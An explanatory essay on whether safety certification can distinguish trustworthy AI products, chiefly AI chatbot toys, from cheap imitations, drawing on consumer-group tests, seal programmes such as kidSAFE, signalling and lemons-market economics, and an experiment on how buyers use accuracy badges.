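# Whether safety certification can distinguish trustworthy AI products from cheap imitations

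## Why buyers cannot judge the safety of an AI product, and what a certificate is meant to add

In safety certification, an outside body checks a product, or the organisation behind it, against a written standard and publicly states that it meets that standard. Makers of toys, appliances and medical devices have used certification for decades, but it is newer for artificial intelligence (AI). In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) found one programme already launched in Malta and several others proposed or in development. All such schemes serve buyers who cannot test a product themselves. However, a dishonest seller can forge a certificate, buy one from a lenient assessor or attach one to goods that nobody tested. How much these abuses matter for AI depends first on what buyers can see for themselves.

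In November 2026, Amazon's US site offered more than 50 toys with a chatbot inside, at prices from $29 to $499, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Suppose a parent compares two plush animals, one at $29 and one at $120, and both sellers describe their toy as private and safe for small children. The parent cannot test either description before paying.

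Price is a poor guide to the safety of an AI product. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report. A $120 panda from the brand GoLabs gave the researchers a ten-point list of places to find knives around the house. The Kumma bear from FoloToy, priced at $99 a year earlier, cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. In 2025 the bear had done so badly in PIRG's tests that FoloToy suspended sales for a time. The more expensive panda offered less protection, though two toys are too few to show how price and safety are related in general.

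Sellers' descriptions were unreliable even on simple points such as age. In *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition*, written for a coalition of child-advocacy groups, Verghese (2026) reported that many listings had "for kids 3+" in the title and an age setting of 16 to 18 elsewhere on the page. Most of the sellers were little-known third-party vendors. Giella (2026) reported in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that Amazon has since removed a number of these toys and now requires brands to get approval before selling them.

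### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a shirt, before paying for it. With an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, the buyer learns the quality by using it. With a credence good, such as a car repair or a vitamin supplement, the buyer cannot judge the quality even afterwards. *ForgeSystem* (2026), a paper on production by AI agents, applies the same classification to what those agents make. An AI product usually has attributes of all three kinds.

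Speed and fluency are search attributes, meaning that buyers can judge them before purchase. Anyone can try a free chatbot for ten minutes, and a video of a toy in conversation shows whether it answers promptly and in natural sentences. A cheap product can easily match an expensive one on both, because its maker can build on a large developer's language model.

Reliability on the buyer's own task is mostly an experience attribute. A shopkeeper who lets an AI assistant answer customers' emails can recognise a wrong delivery date, and so will know in a few weeks how often the assistant gets the delivery terms wrong. Reliability is closer to a credence attribute for someone who asks for an explanation of a blood test, because that person often cannot recognise a wrong answer. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) notes that users often cannot verify an AI system's quality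 before or after use, and that providers have reason to publish favourable information and hide the rest.

Safety in rare cases is a credence attribute, meaning that buyers cannot judge it even after using the product. Suppose a toy gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000, and a child has 1,000 conversations with it in a year. If the failures are independent, about 90% of families will see nothing wrong all year, yet across 10,000 families the toy will produce about 1,000 dangerous answers. One family's experience is therefore almost no evidence of whether the toy is safe, while a body that pooled the records, or tested the toy some tens of thousands of times, would find the fault. A short trial may also miss faults that depend on the length of the conversation. In PIRG's tests, the safety filters of the GoLabs panda and of a plastic bunny from Alilo became less reliable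 as the chats went on. Parents may also miss a dangerous answer because they are not in the room. "If a toy breaks, we know it right away," PIRG's Teresa Murray said in ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns*, contrasting this with toxic chemicals and with a chatbot's unwelcome behaviour.

How a product handles data is even harder to observe. A toy that sends recordings to an insecure server plays the same as one that does not. Bondu, a maker of AI plush toys, left more than 50,000 logs of children's chats on an unsecured web portal, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026). Anyone with a Gmail account could read them. Security researchers found the flaw, which a parent could not have discovered by watching the toy. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with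 children* (2026) points out that Bondu's own account of its safety work described 18 months of beta testing but left out security and privacy.

Cihon and colleagues add a further class, Potemkin attributes. Outsiders can identify a credence attribute only with repeated observation or at great cost, and they cannot identify a Potemkin attribute at all without information from inside the firm. One example is how thoroughly a developer tested a system before release. Experts and advocacy groups raised this kind of problem when they wrote to six toy companies, according to Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*. They complained that the companies disclosed too little about which language models they used, how they had tested the products and what happened to the data.

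When buyers cannot see quality, careful sellers have trouble charging for it. Good sellers then leave the market and bad ones enter, a process called adverse selection, which George Akerlof modelled with used cars. A certificate is one attempt to stop this process.

### The chain from standard to buyer

People use the vocabulary of certification loosely, and sellers sometimes benefit from the looseness. The terms have these meanings:

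| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Certificate | A statement by an assessor that a product or organisation meets a stated standard |
| Conformity mark | A symbol on a product, such as the EU's CE mark, declaring that it meets the rules that apply to it |
| Label | A short public sign of quality shown to buyers, whoever issues it |
| Audit | An examination of a product or organisation against stated criteria, which may or may not end in a certificate |
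| Self-declaration | A claim of conformity that the manufacturer makes without an outside assessor |
| Assessor | The outside body that tests, audits or certifies |
| Accreditation | Official recognition that an assessor is competent and independent |

kidSAFE, a private US programme for children's digital products, illustrates how certification works. The standard for its "COPPA-certified" seal combines kidSAFE's own safety rules with requirements based on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the US law on collecting children's data online. kidSAFE's *About our seals* lists procedures for parental consent and data security among these requirements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, approved kidSAFE as a COPPA programme in 2014, a step close to accreditation. As the assessor, kidSAFE examines the product and issues the certificate. The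 seller then displays the seal on the box or product page, where the buyer sees it.

The seller pays the assessor. To get kidSAFE's "SAFE Certified" seal, a company first pays for membership. It then undergoes an audit, fixes any gaps with kidSAFE's guidance, receives the seal and renews its membership each year. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which runs a similar privacy programme, also requires a contract and an annual fee before it assesses anything, according to its *Privacy Certified Seals*. Standards bodies commonly sell copies of their standards, and accreditation bodies charge the assessors they recognise. The certificate is supposedly for the buyer's benefit, but the buyer pays the assessor only indirectly, through the price of the product.

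The assessor's customer is the firm it assesses. kidSAFE also sells consulting to companies that want help preparing for certification or more support alongside it. In a company announcement, Mammoth Times' *Miko AI Powered Robot Companions Are kidSAFE COPPA Certified* (2025), kidSAFE's founder, Shai Samet, praised the toy maker Miko and argued that industry and the public should encourage more products like Miko's. This doesn't prove that kidSAFE's judgments are lenient. An assessor has a reason to be strict, because its seal will eventually become worthless if it passes everyone. But the fee also gives it a reason to keep its clients, and the buyer cannot see which motive is stronger.

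Sellers also have reasons to pay for certification that have little to do with parents. FTC approval gives COPPA-certified members "deemed compliance" with the law, so the seal is worth having even if no customer looks at it. Walmart also told Newsweek that it blocks AI toys for children that do not meet its certification requirements, Giella reported, so shoppers there depend on the certificate even if they don't read it.

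A certificate is supposed to add evidence about the attributes a buyer cannot observe, and someone other than the seller has to gather that evidence. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, treats independent evaluation as a prerequisite for certification. Cihon and colleagues define certification more broadly to include self-certification, but they warn that self-certification involves a conflict of interest. They recommend that qualified independent assessors collect their own evidence and assess continuously rather than once.

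### Three kinds of cheap imitation

Cheap AI products can imitate trustworthy ones in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

Some sellers advertise a well-known AI model but serve a different one, usually cheaper. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined third-party services that claim to resell access to such models and found one whose supposed GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, behaved more like Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. Even if the well-known model deserves its certificates, they do not apply to the model the buyer is actually using. It can also be unclear which model a toy uses. When US senators wrote to Miko and the toy maker Curio in February 2026, they had to ask both companies which AI models their products used.

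Some sellers copy a careful competitor's safety claims without impersonating that competitor. Such a seller writes "safe for ages 3 and up" because its competitors do, and no independent party has checked. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported that campaigners found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. Some of these toys may be safe, but their makers have no inexpensive way to prove it. Certification addresses this kind of imitation most directly, because any seller can copy a claim for free but an honest certificate requires a test.

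A product's certificate may be false or empty. The seller may forge it, obtain it from an assessor who did not look closely, or hold a genuine one that covers much less than buyers assume. Buyers can easily read too much into a label. The "kidSAFE LISTED" seal requires only that a product be designed and intended for children, families or schools. kidSAFE recommends it for firms on low budgets and for products "not yet ready to be tested for certification". kidSAFE does not present the seal as a certificate, but a hurried parent could easily mistake it for one.

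Miko said in December 2025 that its Miko 3 robot had held the COPPA seal for three years. Two months later, Senate staff testing a Miko 3 found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the toy's audio responses. There were thousands of replies to children, going back to December, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn (2026). The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data* reports that Miko took the data down after the senators wrote. Data security is part of the standard behind the seal, so the exposure counts against the seal, but it does not show whether kidSAFE missed the fault or Miko introduced it after the last review. The senators asked what testing kidSAFE had done before certifying the robot. In a letter to Curio about a 2024 kidSAFE audit, they also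 asked which "potentially problematic topics" the assessor had tried on the toy (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026).

Other evaluators reached different verdicts on the same robot. According to Miko, PIRG's 2026 report named it the platform with the most consistent safety guardrails. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), based on tests of the Miko 3 and two other toys, rated AI toys as a category "Unacceptable", counting attachment and developmental risks as well as privacy. A privacy certificate could be accurate and still not cover attachment or developmental risks. Cihon and colleagues use "symbol-substance decoupling" for cases where a certified product does not meet the standard, and "means-ends decoupling" for cases where meeting the standard does not achieve the scheme's purpose.

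### What it takes to distinguish

For a certificate to distinguish trustworthy products from imitations, certified products must be more likely to be safe than uncertified ones, and buyers must be able to check that a certificate is real.

The first requirement is about proportions. Let p be the share of all products that are safe, s the share of safe products that carry the certificate, and f the forgery rate, meaning the share of bad products that carry it anyway, by whatever route. The chance that a certified product is safe is then

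p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f),

which is higher than p only when s is greater than f. Take 100 toys of which 20 are safe, and let 15 of the safe ones hold a certificate. With a forgery rate of 10%, eight of the 80 bad toys hold one too. A certified toy is then safe in 15 cases out of 23, or 65%, against about 6% for an uncertified toy. With a forgery rate of 75%, 60 bad toys hold the certificate, and a toy is safe in 20% of cases with or without it. The certificate has become decoration, even though every safe toy that carries it earned it.

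These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a certificate can remain informative despite some cheating. If careful small firms cannot afford the fee, however, s falls, and the same forgery rate may make the certificate uninformative.

The second requirement is that buyers can check a seal against a source the seller does not control, because a picture of a seal on a product page is easy to copy. ESRB's *Kids Seal Certified Products* is one such source, a public list where a parent can look up a product by name. kidSAFE also has a member directory, but it includes products with the LISTED seal, so a parent has to check which seal a product holds.

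Unlike a wooden toy, an AI toy can change after it is sold. Pendley (2026) warned in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* that the company can change the software remotely, so a bear bought in November may behave differently by February. ESRB follows its initial assessment with biannual reviews, and kidSAFE's members renew every year. A company that switched to a cheaper model the week after a review could keep displaying a genuine seal for months, and a parent who looked it up would find it valid.

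## Economic theory of when a mark separates good sellers from bad

Adverse selection can ruin a market even if no buyer is fooled. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed this for the used-car market, where sellers know more about a car's faults than buyers do. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.)

Suppose a good AI toy is worth 100 to buyers and costs 70 to make, while a bad one is worth 20 and costs 5. Suppose also that sellers can charge whatever buyers think a toy is worth. If buyers could tell the toys apart, a good seller would earn 30 per toy and a bad seller 15. Because buyers can't, they offer one price for both. If half the toys are good, that price is 60, the average of 100 and 20. Good sellers would lose 10 on every toy, so they leave. Buyers then realise that only bad toys remain and offer 20.

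Good sellers stay only if the average toy is worth at least 70. If g is the share of good toys, this means

100g + 20(1 − g) ≥ 70,

or g ≥ 62.5%. A market just above this line is still fragile. When 70% of toys are good, the price is 76, which leaves a good seller 6 per toy and a bad seller 71. Profits like that attract more bad sellers, and each new one lowers the price for everyone. A seller who improves its toy, meanwhile, raises the average only slightly and shares the benefit with all its competitors. Erlei and colleagues varied the share of bad products in a simulated AI market to see how people respond.

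With 100 toys, half of them good, the collapse destroys 50 × 30 = 1,500 in gains from trade. Nobody is cheated, since buyers pay 20 for toys worth 20. Akerlof therefore counted the loss of honest business as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose. In his own example, no cars sell at any price. Car quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At any price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A car of that quality is worth only three quarters of p to buyers, so they refuse to pay p.

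### What a mark must cost a bad seller

A mark, such as a certificate, a label or a conformity mark, could keep good sellers in business. If buyers trusted it, they would pay 100 for a marked toy and 20 for any other. A good seller would then earn 30 instead of nothing, so it would pay up to 30 for the mark. But a bad seller with the mark could sell a toy worth 20 for 100, raising its profit from 15 to 95, so it would pay up to 80. If anyone could buy the mark, any price high enough to keep bad sellers out would also keep good sellers out.

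Spence (1973) worked out the general condition in *Job Market Signaling*, which studies education as a signal to employers. A signal can distinguish able workers only if it is harder or more expensive for less able workers to get. For sellers, this means a mark must cost bad sellers more than they gain from it and good sellers less than they gain. In the toy market, it must cost a bad seller more than 80 per toy and a good seller less than 30.

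In Spence's example, workers produce either 1 or 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers one half. The less productive workers won't get y* units if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive workers will if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so the requirement separates the two groups when y* is between 1 and 2. If y* is below 1, everyone meets the requirement, and if it is above 2, nobody does, so in both cases the employer can't tell the workers apart. Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts workers perfectly, but a higher one costs the more productive workers more and gives the employer no extra information. A safety standard can be wasteful in the same way if it requires more paperwork than is needed to deter bad sellers.

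An honest test creates the difference in cost that Spence's condition requires. A good seller's toy passes as it is, but a bad seller has to build a good toy first, which costs 65 more per unit. Some bad sellers may do so, since they would then earn 30 minus the fee, which is more than their current 15 if the fee is below 15. An honest mark can therefore improve products as well as identify the good ones. Forgery removes this incentive, because a forger gets the price of 100 without spending the extra 65.

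### When forgery pays

A seller who cares only about money will forge a mark if

G > C + q × L,

where G is the extra profit from the mark, C is the cost of forging it, q is the chance of detection and L is the penalty that the authorities or the market actually collect.

A seller with 1,000 bad toys might gain 80,000 from a false mark. If a convincing fake certificate costs 500 and the chance of detection is 5%, forgery pays until the penalty reaches 1.59 million. Even a fine of 2 million would not deter the seller if its company owns only 10,000, because the expected penalty would then be 500 and forgery would still earn 79,000. *On Fraud and Certification of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Arguedas and Blanco, 2014) models firms that falsely claim to behave responsibly, and the credibility of their claims also depends on the expected fine.

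Each term in the rule suggests a remedy. A mark that is hard to copy raises C, which is why a field experiment with watermelon sellers used laser-cut labels as well as stickers. A public register of certificates raises q. Raising L is harder, because someone has to find the seller and the seller must have something to lose.

A seller who can close and reopen under a new name loses at most the cost of starting again, unless a court can reach the owner personally. Suppose a new account costs 300 and losing its old customer reviews costs the seller another 2,000 in sales. Then L is at most 2,300. Even certain detection would not deter this seller if it came after the 1,000 toys had sold, because 80,000 is far more than 500 + 2,300.

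*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses how people who cheat and return under new names affect everyone else. In its model, players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. If names are permanent, players can punish cheats, and they cooperate nearly all the time. If players can change names freely, a cheat can return looking like an honest newcomer. Veterans then have to treat newcomers badly to deter cheats from starting again, so an honest new toy maker is worse off because other sellers vanish. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does substantially better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. If a tenth of the players leave in each period, treating newcomers this way loses about 5% of the gains from cooperation.

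Friedman and Resnick considered charging an entry fee for each new name, but a fee that deters rich cheats also excludes honest people with little money. They also considered a bond that the seller forfeits for cheating, but this needs an authority to decide who cheated. They favoured an identifier that a trusted intermediary issues only once to each person. An assessor could do something similar by certifying a verified owner rather than a shop name.

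### What a buyer can infer from a mark

The earlier formula for what a certificate tells a buyer becomes simpler if all good products carry the mark. With b for the share of bad products and f again for the forgery rate, it is

P(good | mark) = (1 − b) / ((1 − b) + b·f).

The table applies this to the toy market, where a good toy is worth 100 and a bad one 20. The last column is the price buyers would pay for a marked toy.

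| Share of bad products (b) | Forgery rate (f) | Chance that a marked product is good | Price of a marked product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 95% | 96 |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 73 |
| 90% | 5% | 69% | 75 |
| 90% | 50% | 18% | 35 |

If 5% of bad products carry a forged mark, the mark is nearly conclusive in a market where half the products are bad, but leaves a lot of doubt in one where 90% are bad. Out of 1,000 products in the second market, all 100 good ones carry the mark, but so do 45 of the 900 bad ones. A larger share of imitations therefore weakens the mark even if each imitator is no more likely to forge it and the assessor has done nothing wrong.

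With a forgery rate of 5%, a mark multiplies the odds that a product is good by 20, whatever share of products is good. If half the products are good, odds of 1 to 1 become 20 to 1. If a tenth are good, odds of 1 to 9 become only 20 to 9.

Marked products also form their own lemons market. Good sellers still need a price of at least 70, so at least 62.5% of marked toys must be good. If half of all toys are bad, good sellers stay as long as the forgery rate is no higher than 60%. If 90% are bad, they leave once it exceeds about 7%. A certification fee of 10 per toy lowers these limits to 33% and just under 4%. Forgery becomes less profitable as the price falls, but not enough to keep good sellers in the market, because a forger still gains 50 per toy at a price of 70.

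These figures assume that every good seller has the mark. If only half have it, the 69% in the table falls to 53%. The good sellers without the mark may be worse off than if it did not exist. Suppose 70 of 100 toys are good and, without any mark, all 100 sell for 76. If 30 of the good ones are then certified, only 40 of the other 70 are good, and the price of an uncertified toy falls to about 66. The 40 good toys leave the market, although their quality has not changed. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim (2019), in *Welfare Effects of Certification under Latent Adverse Selection*, found this effect in a fuller model. If certification is costly or inaccurate, it can make society as a whole worse off, mainly because the uncertified market collapses.

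### The assessor's incentives

The forgery rate includes bad products that an assessor passed, so it depends on the assessor's motives as well as the seller's.

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a monopoly assessor that can choose what to publish. In the markets he considered, the assessor does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. In a simplified example, toys range evenly in value from 0 to 100 and cost nothing to make, and buyers who can't tell them apart pay 50 for any of them. The assessor offers to certify every toy that is not worthless, for a fee just under 50. Buyers then assume an uncertified toy is worthless, so sellers have to pay the fee. Certified toys still sell for 50, but almost all of that goes to the assessor, and buyers have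 learned very little about any toy's value.

This result has limits. Lizzeri also showed that competition between assessors can lead to full disclosure. Sellers in his model cannot change their quality, and *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that an assessor must reveal something once sellers need a reason to invest in quality. A pass/fail certificate also need not set a low standard. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (2019), DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a monopoly assessor would set a higher standard and test fewer products. Such certificates are common. Underwriters Laboratory, a US product-safety certifier, typically keeps exact test results confidential, according to *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how certifiers report quality.

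*Informative Certification*, by Celik and Strausz (2026), may be the most relevant extension for AI because it models sellers who only partly know how good their own products are. An assessor can reveal what a seller already believes or run tests that produce new information. Celik and Strausz show that a monopoly assessor fully reveals the seller's beliefs by offering certificates at different prices and letting everyone see which one the seller buys. But it limits new testing. If it offered weak sellers an informative test, strong sellers would want that test too, since they are more likely to do well on it, and the assessor would have to leave them more profit to stop them from switching. In one worked example, the assessor does no informative testing even though testing is free. AI developers often do not know how their systems behave in rare cases, so buyers most need new testing, which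 this assessor has a reason to restrict.

Competition between assessors also lets a seller shop for a lenient one. Shopping around can work even if every assessor is honest. If each one independently passes 5% of bad products by mistake, a seller who tries up to ten assessors and shows buyers only a pass will succeed 40% of the time. In a market where 90% of products are bad, the chance that a marked product is good then falls from 69% to 22%. Real assessors probably make similar mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of trying many of them. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models the same practice among bond issuers. It proposes payment before the issuer sees the rating and compulsory disclosure of every rating an agency produces. Buyers would therefore need a register that lists failed applications as well as successful ones.

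The main check on bribery is the assessor's own reputation. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) models an assessor that can take a bribe to certify a bad product, and buyers who never trust it again once they find out. The assessor stays honest only if its future fees are worth more than the bribe. In the simplest version, testing costs nothing, the assessor charges the monopoly fee, and the most tempting bribe is worth six periods of honest profit. The assessor will refuse that bribe only if it values income one period ahead at 86% or more of the same income today. If it charged 40% of that fee, the threshold would rise to 92%, because it would have less to lose.

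Strausz concludes that honest certification requires high fees and is more likely with a single large assessor, because an assessor that shares the market has less future income to lose if it takes a bribe. This conflicts with Lizzeri's finding that competition can produce full disclosure, since a single assessor has the least reason to publish detailed results. High fees also keep out small, careful firms.

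Strausz's buyers learn a product's true quality after using it, but buyers often can't learn how safe a product is that way. *Certification of Socially Responsible Behavior*, a paper on eco-labels and fair-trade coffee, notes that consumers who cannot judge quality after use also cannot judge whether the certificate is accurate. If buyers discovered only one false certificate in ten, the 86% in Strausz's condition would become 98%. Assessors also have less incentive to be accurate when buyers are trusting. According to a later version of *The Credit Ratings Game*, agencies inflate ratings more in boom times, when more investors take ratings at face value and failures are less likely to damage an agency's reputation.

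Reputation can push an assessor towards leniency. Dranove and Jin's (2010) survey, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, gives the example of car emissions inspectors who win customers by being known for easy passes. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* shows that a monopoly assessor can profit most when it is only moderately accurate, because greater accuracy attracts good sellers but sometimes drives weak ones away.

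Bad sellers can want certification more than good ones do. In the toy market the mark is worth 80 to a bad seller and 30 to a good one, and it may be worth less still to a famous developer that buyers already trust. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus found in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* that eBay UK's "top rated seller" status raised demand more for sellers with shorter track records. Honest newcomers and bad sellers both have short records, so both have a strong reason to apply. If the assessor rejects few applicants, bad products may carry the mark more often than good ones, and buyers would do better to avoid it. Researchers have looked for this pattern among websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe.

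Having buyers pay the assessor creates a different conflict of interest. Buyers want an inspection most when they are unsure about quality. Stahl and Strausz (2017) show that an assessor paid by buyers therefore sets its price to keep the market as opaque as possible. An assessor paid by sellers does not have this incentive.

### Reputation, warranties, liability and platforms

Many markets where buyers cannot see quality before they buy work tolerably well without certificates. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licensing among the institutions that help, and each can replace a certificate under certain conditions.

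Reputation keeps a seller honest if buyers notice bad quality and the seller wants their future business. A toy maker who sells at 100 can save 65 once by shipping a bad toy, but loses 30 on every later sale that falls through because of it. Honesty is more profitable if the toy maker would lose at least three sales when caught. If buyers notice only one bad toy in ten, it would have to lose at least 22. Dranove and Jin add that experience helps little with products people rarely buy, and that buyers often cannot tell whether the product caused a bad outcome. Reputation also does not deter a seller who plans to change its name.

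Warranties satisfy Spence's condition almost automatically, because they cost more to sellers whose products fail more often. Suppose 1% of good toys and 50% of bad toys fail, buyers notice every failure, and the seller promises 200 for each one. The promise costs a good seller 2 per toy and a bad seller 100, which is more than the 80 it would gain by passing as good. But if buyers notice only one failure in 20, the payment has to exceed 3,200, and few small firms could credibly promise that. Dranove and Jin observe that warranties are rare for professional services, whose quality customers find hard to judge even afterwards, and that they often cover only narrow faults such as complete breakdown. A toy maker can easily guarantee that the speaker will work for a year, but guaranteeing that the toy will never give a child harmful advice is much harder.

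Liability law works like a warranty that the seller cannot refuse to give. It can replace a certificate if victims know they were harmed and can prove what caused it, and if the seller has assets or insurance within reach of a court. A large developer with offices in the buyer's country meets the last condition, but a marketplace vendor with no assets there doesn't. Insurers can also have a reason to want strict tests. Fire insurers, for example, pay for the fires that faulty appliances cause, and Dranove and Jin trace Underwriters Laboratories back to a testing bureau that a board of fire insurers set up in 1894.

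Platforms can screen sellers on the buyer's behalf. Akerlof described merchants who make their living by recognising good products and guaranteeing them, and a large online shop could do the same. It sells to the same buyers repeatedly, and it can demand deposits, delay payments and check who owns an account. It will use these powers only if a bad product costs it more than the commission it earns. At a commission of 15%, a platform makes 15 on a bad toy that passes as good and sells for 100, but 3 on the same toy sold honestly for 20. A platform that cannot test safety itself may also ask sellers for certificates, as Walmart does for AI toys, which leaves the buyer as dependent on the assessor as before. Akerlof also warned that such private institutions can concentrate power, with harmful consequences.

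When buyers cannot judge a product's safety even after using it, reputation and warranties help little. Creane and colleagues note that many people see credible third-party certification as the only remedy.

### Where AI products fit the models poorly

Most of these models assume that sellers know how good their products are. Akerlof's car owners do, and so do the sellers in an argument by Grossman and Milgrom, which Dranove and Jin summarise. In that argument, if proof of quality is free, the best seller will provide it to stand out, then the second best will, and so on until only the worst offers none. Buyers could then treat a missing certificate as a bad sign. But an AI developer that has not tested its system thoroughly has no proof to offer, and thorough testing is expensive. An uncertified AI product may therefore be bad, untested or made by a firm that could not afford the certification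 fee.

The models also rank products on a single scale, but an AI assistant may be reliable for adults and unsuitable for children, or handle data carefully and still give poor medical advice. Dranove and Jin cite work showing that sellers who have to disclose one aspect of quality may invest more in it and neglect the others. A privacy certificate could similarly lead a toy maker to invest in privacy and neglect the quality of the toy's conversations.

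The number of bad products is also usually assumed to be fixed. That is unrealistic for AI products, since a new seller can quickly build on an existing language model and open a shop account. Each profitable mark attracts more imitators, so b rises. By the formula above, f would then have to fall for the mark to stay as informative.

Spence's condition is the hardest to meet. The maker of a wooden toy can send the assessor an unusually good sample, but has to manufacture every later toy separately. The seller of an online AI service can send the assessor's questions to an expensive, careful model and everyone else's to a cheap one. Even if the test is strict, a bad seller then has to pay for only a few hours of access to the better model to pass it. To make certification more expensive for bad sellers than for good ones again, the assessor has to test the service repeatedly and without warning,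 as an ordinary customer, or obtain technical proof of which model answers each customer.

The theory fits a business customer of a large developer much better than it fits a parent buying a toy from an unknown vendor. The business buys repeatedly, can log errors and can sue a supplier with assets. The parent has none of these protections and so depends far more on the mark.

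## Experiments with buyers of AI systems

A certification mark can keep good sellers in business only if buyers respond to it sensibly. Real buyers may overlook it, trust it too much, or reject a product even when they know it is good. Researchers have studied this in two ways. Erlei and colleagues built a simulated market in which people earned money by relying on good AI systems and avoiding bad ones. Others have shown people imaginary AI products, some with a label, and asked how much they would trust each one.

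### A simulated market

Erlei and colleagues recruited 330 people online. Each person made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan application and whether a hotel review was genuine. For every decision, participants could answer on their own or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

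A good system was right 90% of the time and a bad one 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right 55% of the time. A decision was therefore worth an average of 27 coins with a good system, 4.5 with a bad one and 16.5 without AI. A coin toss would be right far more often than a bad system, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much users lose by relying on an ordinary cheap AI product.

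Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Participants did not know the number, but they found out after each decision whether the answer had been right. Ten new systems then replaced the old ones. Participants could not find a good system and stay with it the way a customer of a real AI service would, so no seller could earn a reputation.

The groups also saw different information. Under "no disclosure", participants saw only the systems' names. Under "partial disclosure", they also saw each system's accuracy in an outside test, which worked as a badge. Every good system scored about 90%, but so did a third of the bad ones, which did badly only on the participants' own problems. The other bad systems scored about 65%. Participants could therefore rule out any system with a low score but couldn't be sure that one with a high score was good. Each combination of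 these conditions had 50 participants. Another 30 people faced nine bad systems with "full disclosure", which added a score for the quality of the training data and so revealed which system was good.

In the terms used earlier, all good products carry this badge and the forgery rate is one third. The formula for what a buyer can infer from a mark then gives the chances in the second column below. The last two columns show a participant's expected gain or loss, in coins per decision, from delegating instead of deciding alone.

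| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system with the badge is good | Gain from delegating without the badge | Gain from delegating with the badge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 3.75 | 7.69 |
| 6 | 66.7% | −3 | 3 |
| 9 | 25% | −9.75 | −6.38 |

With six bad systems, for example, a system picked at random earns 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins on average, which is 3 fewer than deciding alone. Six systems carry the badge and four of them are good, so a system with the badge earns 19.5 coins on average, or 3 more than deciding alone. Erlei and colleagues' figures for three and nine bad systems differ somewhat from these but have the same signs, so the predictions are the same.

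The badge should therefore matter most when six systems are bad, because delegating is then a good choice with the badge but a mistake without it. When three are bad, people should delegate even without a badge, and the badge only helps them choose which system to use. When nine are bad, they should ignore the AI systems with or without a badge.

### What participants did with the badge

Participants used AI less when more of the systems were bad, but they adjusted far too little. Across the groups with and without the badge, they delegated about 60% of decisions with three bad systems, 48% with six and 33% with nine, even though delegating lost them money when nine were bad.

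Participants overestimated the number of bad systems when three were bad and underestimated it when six or nine were. Their estimates did not improve significantly over the 30 rounds, even though they received feedback after every decision. Parents get no such feedback on whether an AI toy is safe, so they will probably learn even less from experience.

The badge had no clear effect on how often people delegated, but it made them choose better systems. Without it, the share of delegated decisions that went to bad systems was close to the share of bad systems in the market. With it, the odds of choosing a bad system fell by about 91% when the market had three bad systems, 60% when it had six and 55% when it had nine. The table converts these odds into approximate percentages and gives the badge's value in coins.

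| Bad systems out of ten | Delegated decisions going to a bad system, without the badge | The same, with the badge | Result of picking any system with the badge | Extra coins per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 4% | 12.5% | 36 |
| 6 | 60% | 37% | 33% | 24 |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 75% | 8 |

The conversion is rough. Nobody who relied on the badge alone could expect to do better than 12.5% in the first row, so the 4% is probably too low. The 8-coin gain in the last row is too small to distinguish from chance.

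The badge helped less as the number of bad systems rose. Erlei and colleagues judge that participants chose bad systems about as rarely as possible when three were bad, but 15 percentage points too often when six were bad and 55 points too often when nine were. They suggest that a badge takes more mental effort to interpret when more of the badges are misleading, or that the most capable participants had stopped delegating. Most of the decline may have a simpler cause. With nine bad systems, three of the four systems with the badge are bad, so a person who always picks one of the four will choose a bad system 75% of the time. Participants did so 80% of the time, which is not much worse. The 55-point excess must refer to a stricter benchmark, since 75 and 55 add up to more than 100. On this reading, participants used the badge about as well as anyone could, and their mistake was to delegate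 at all.

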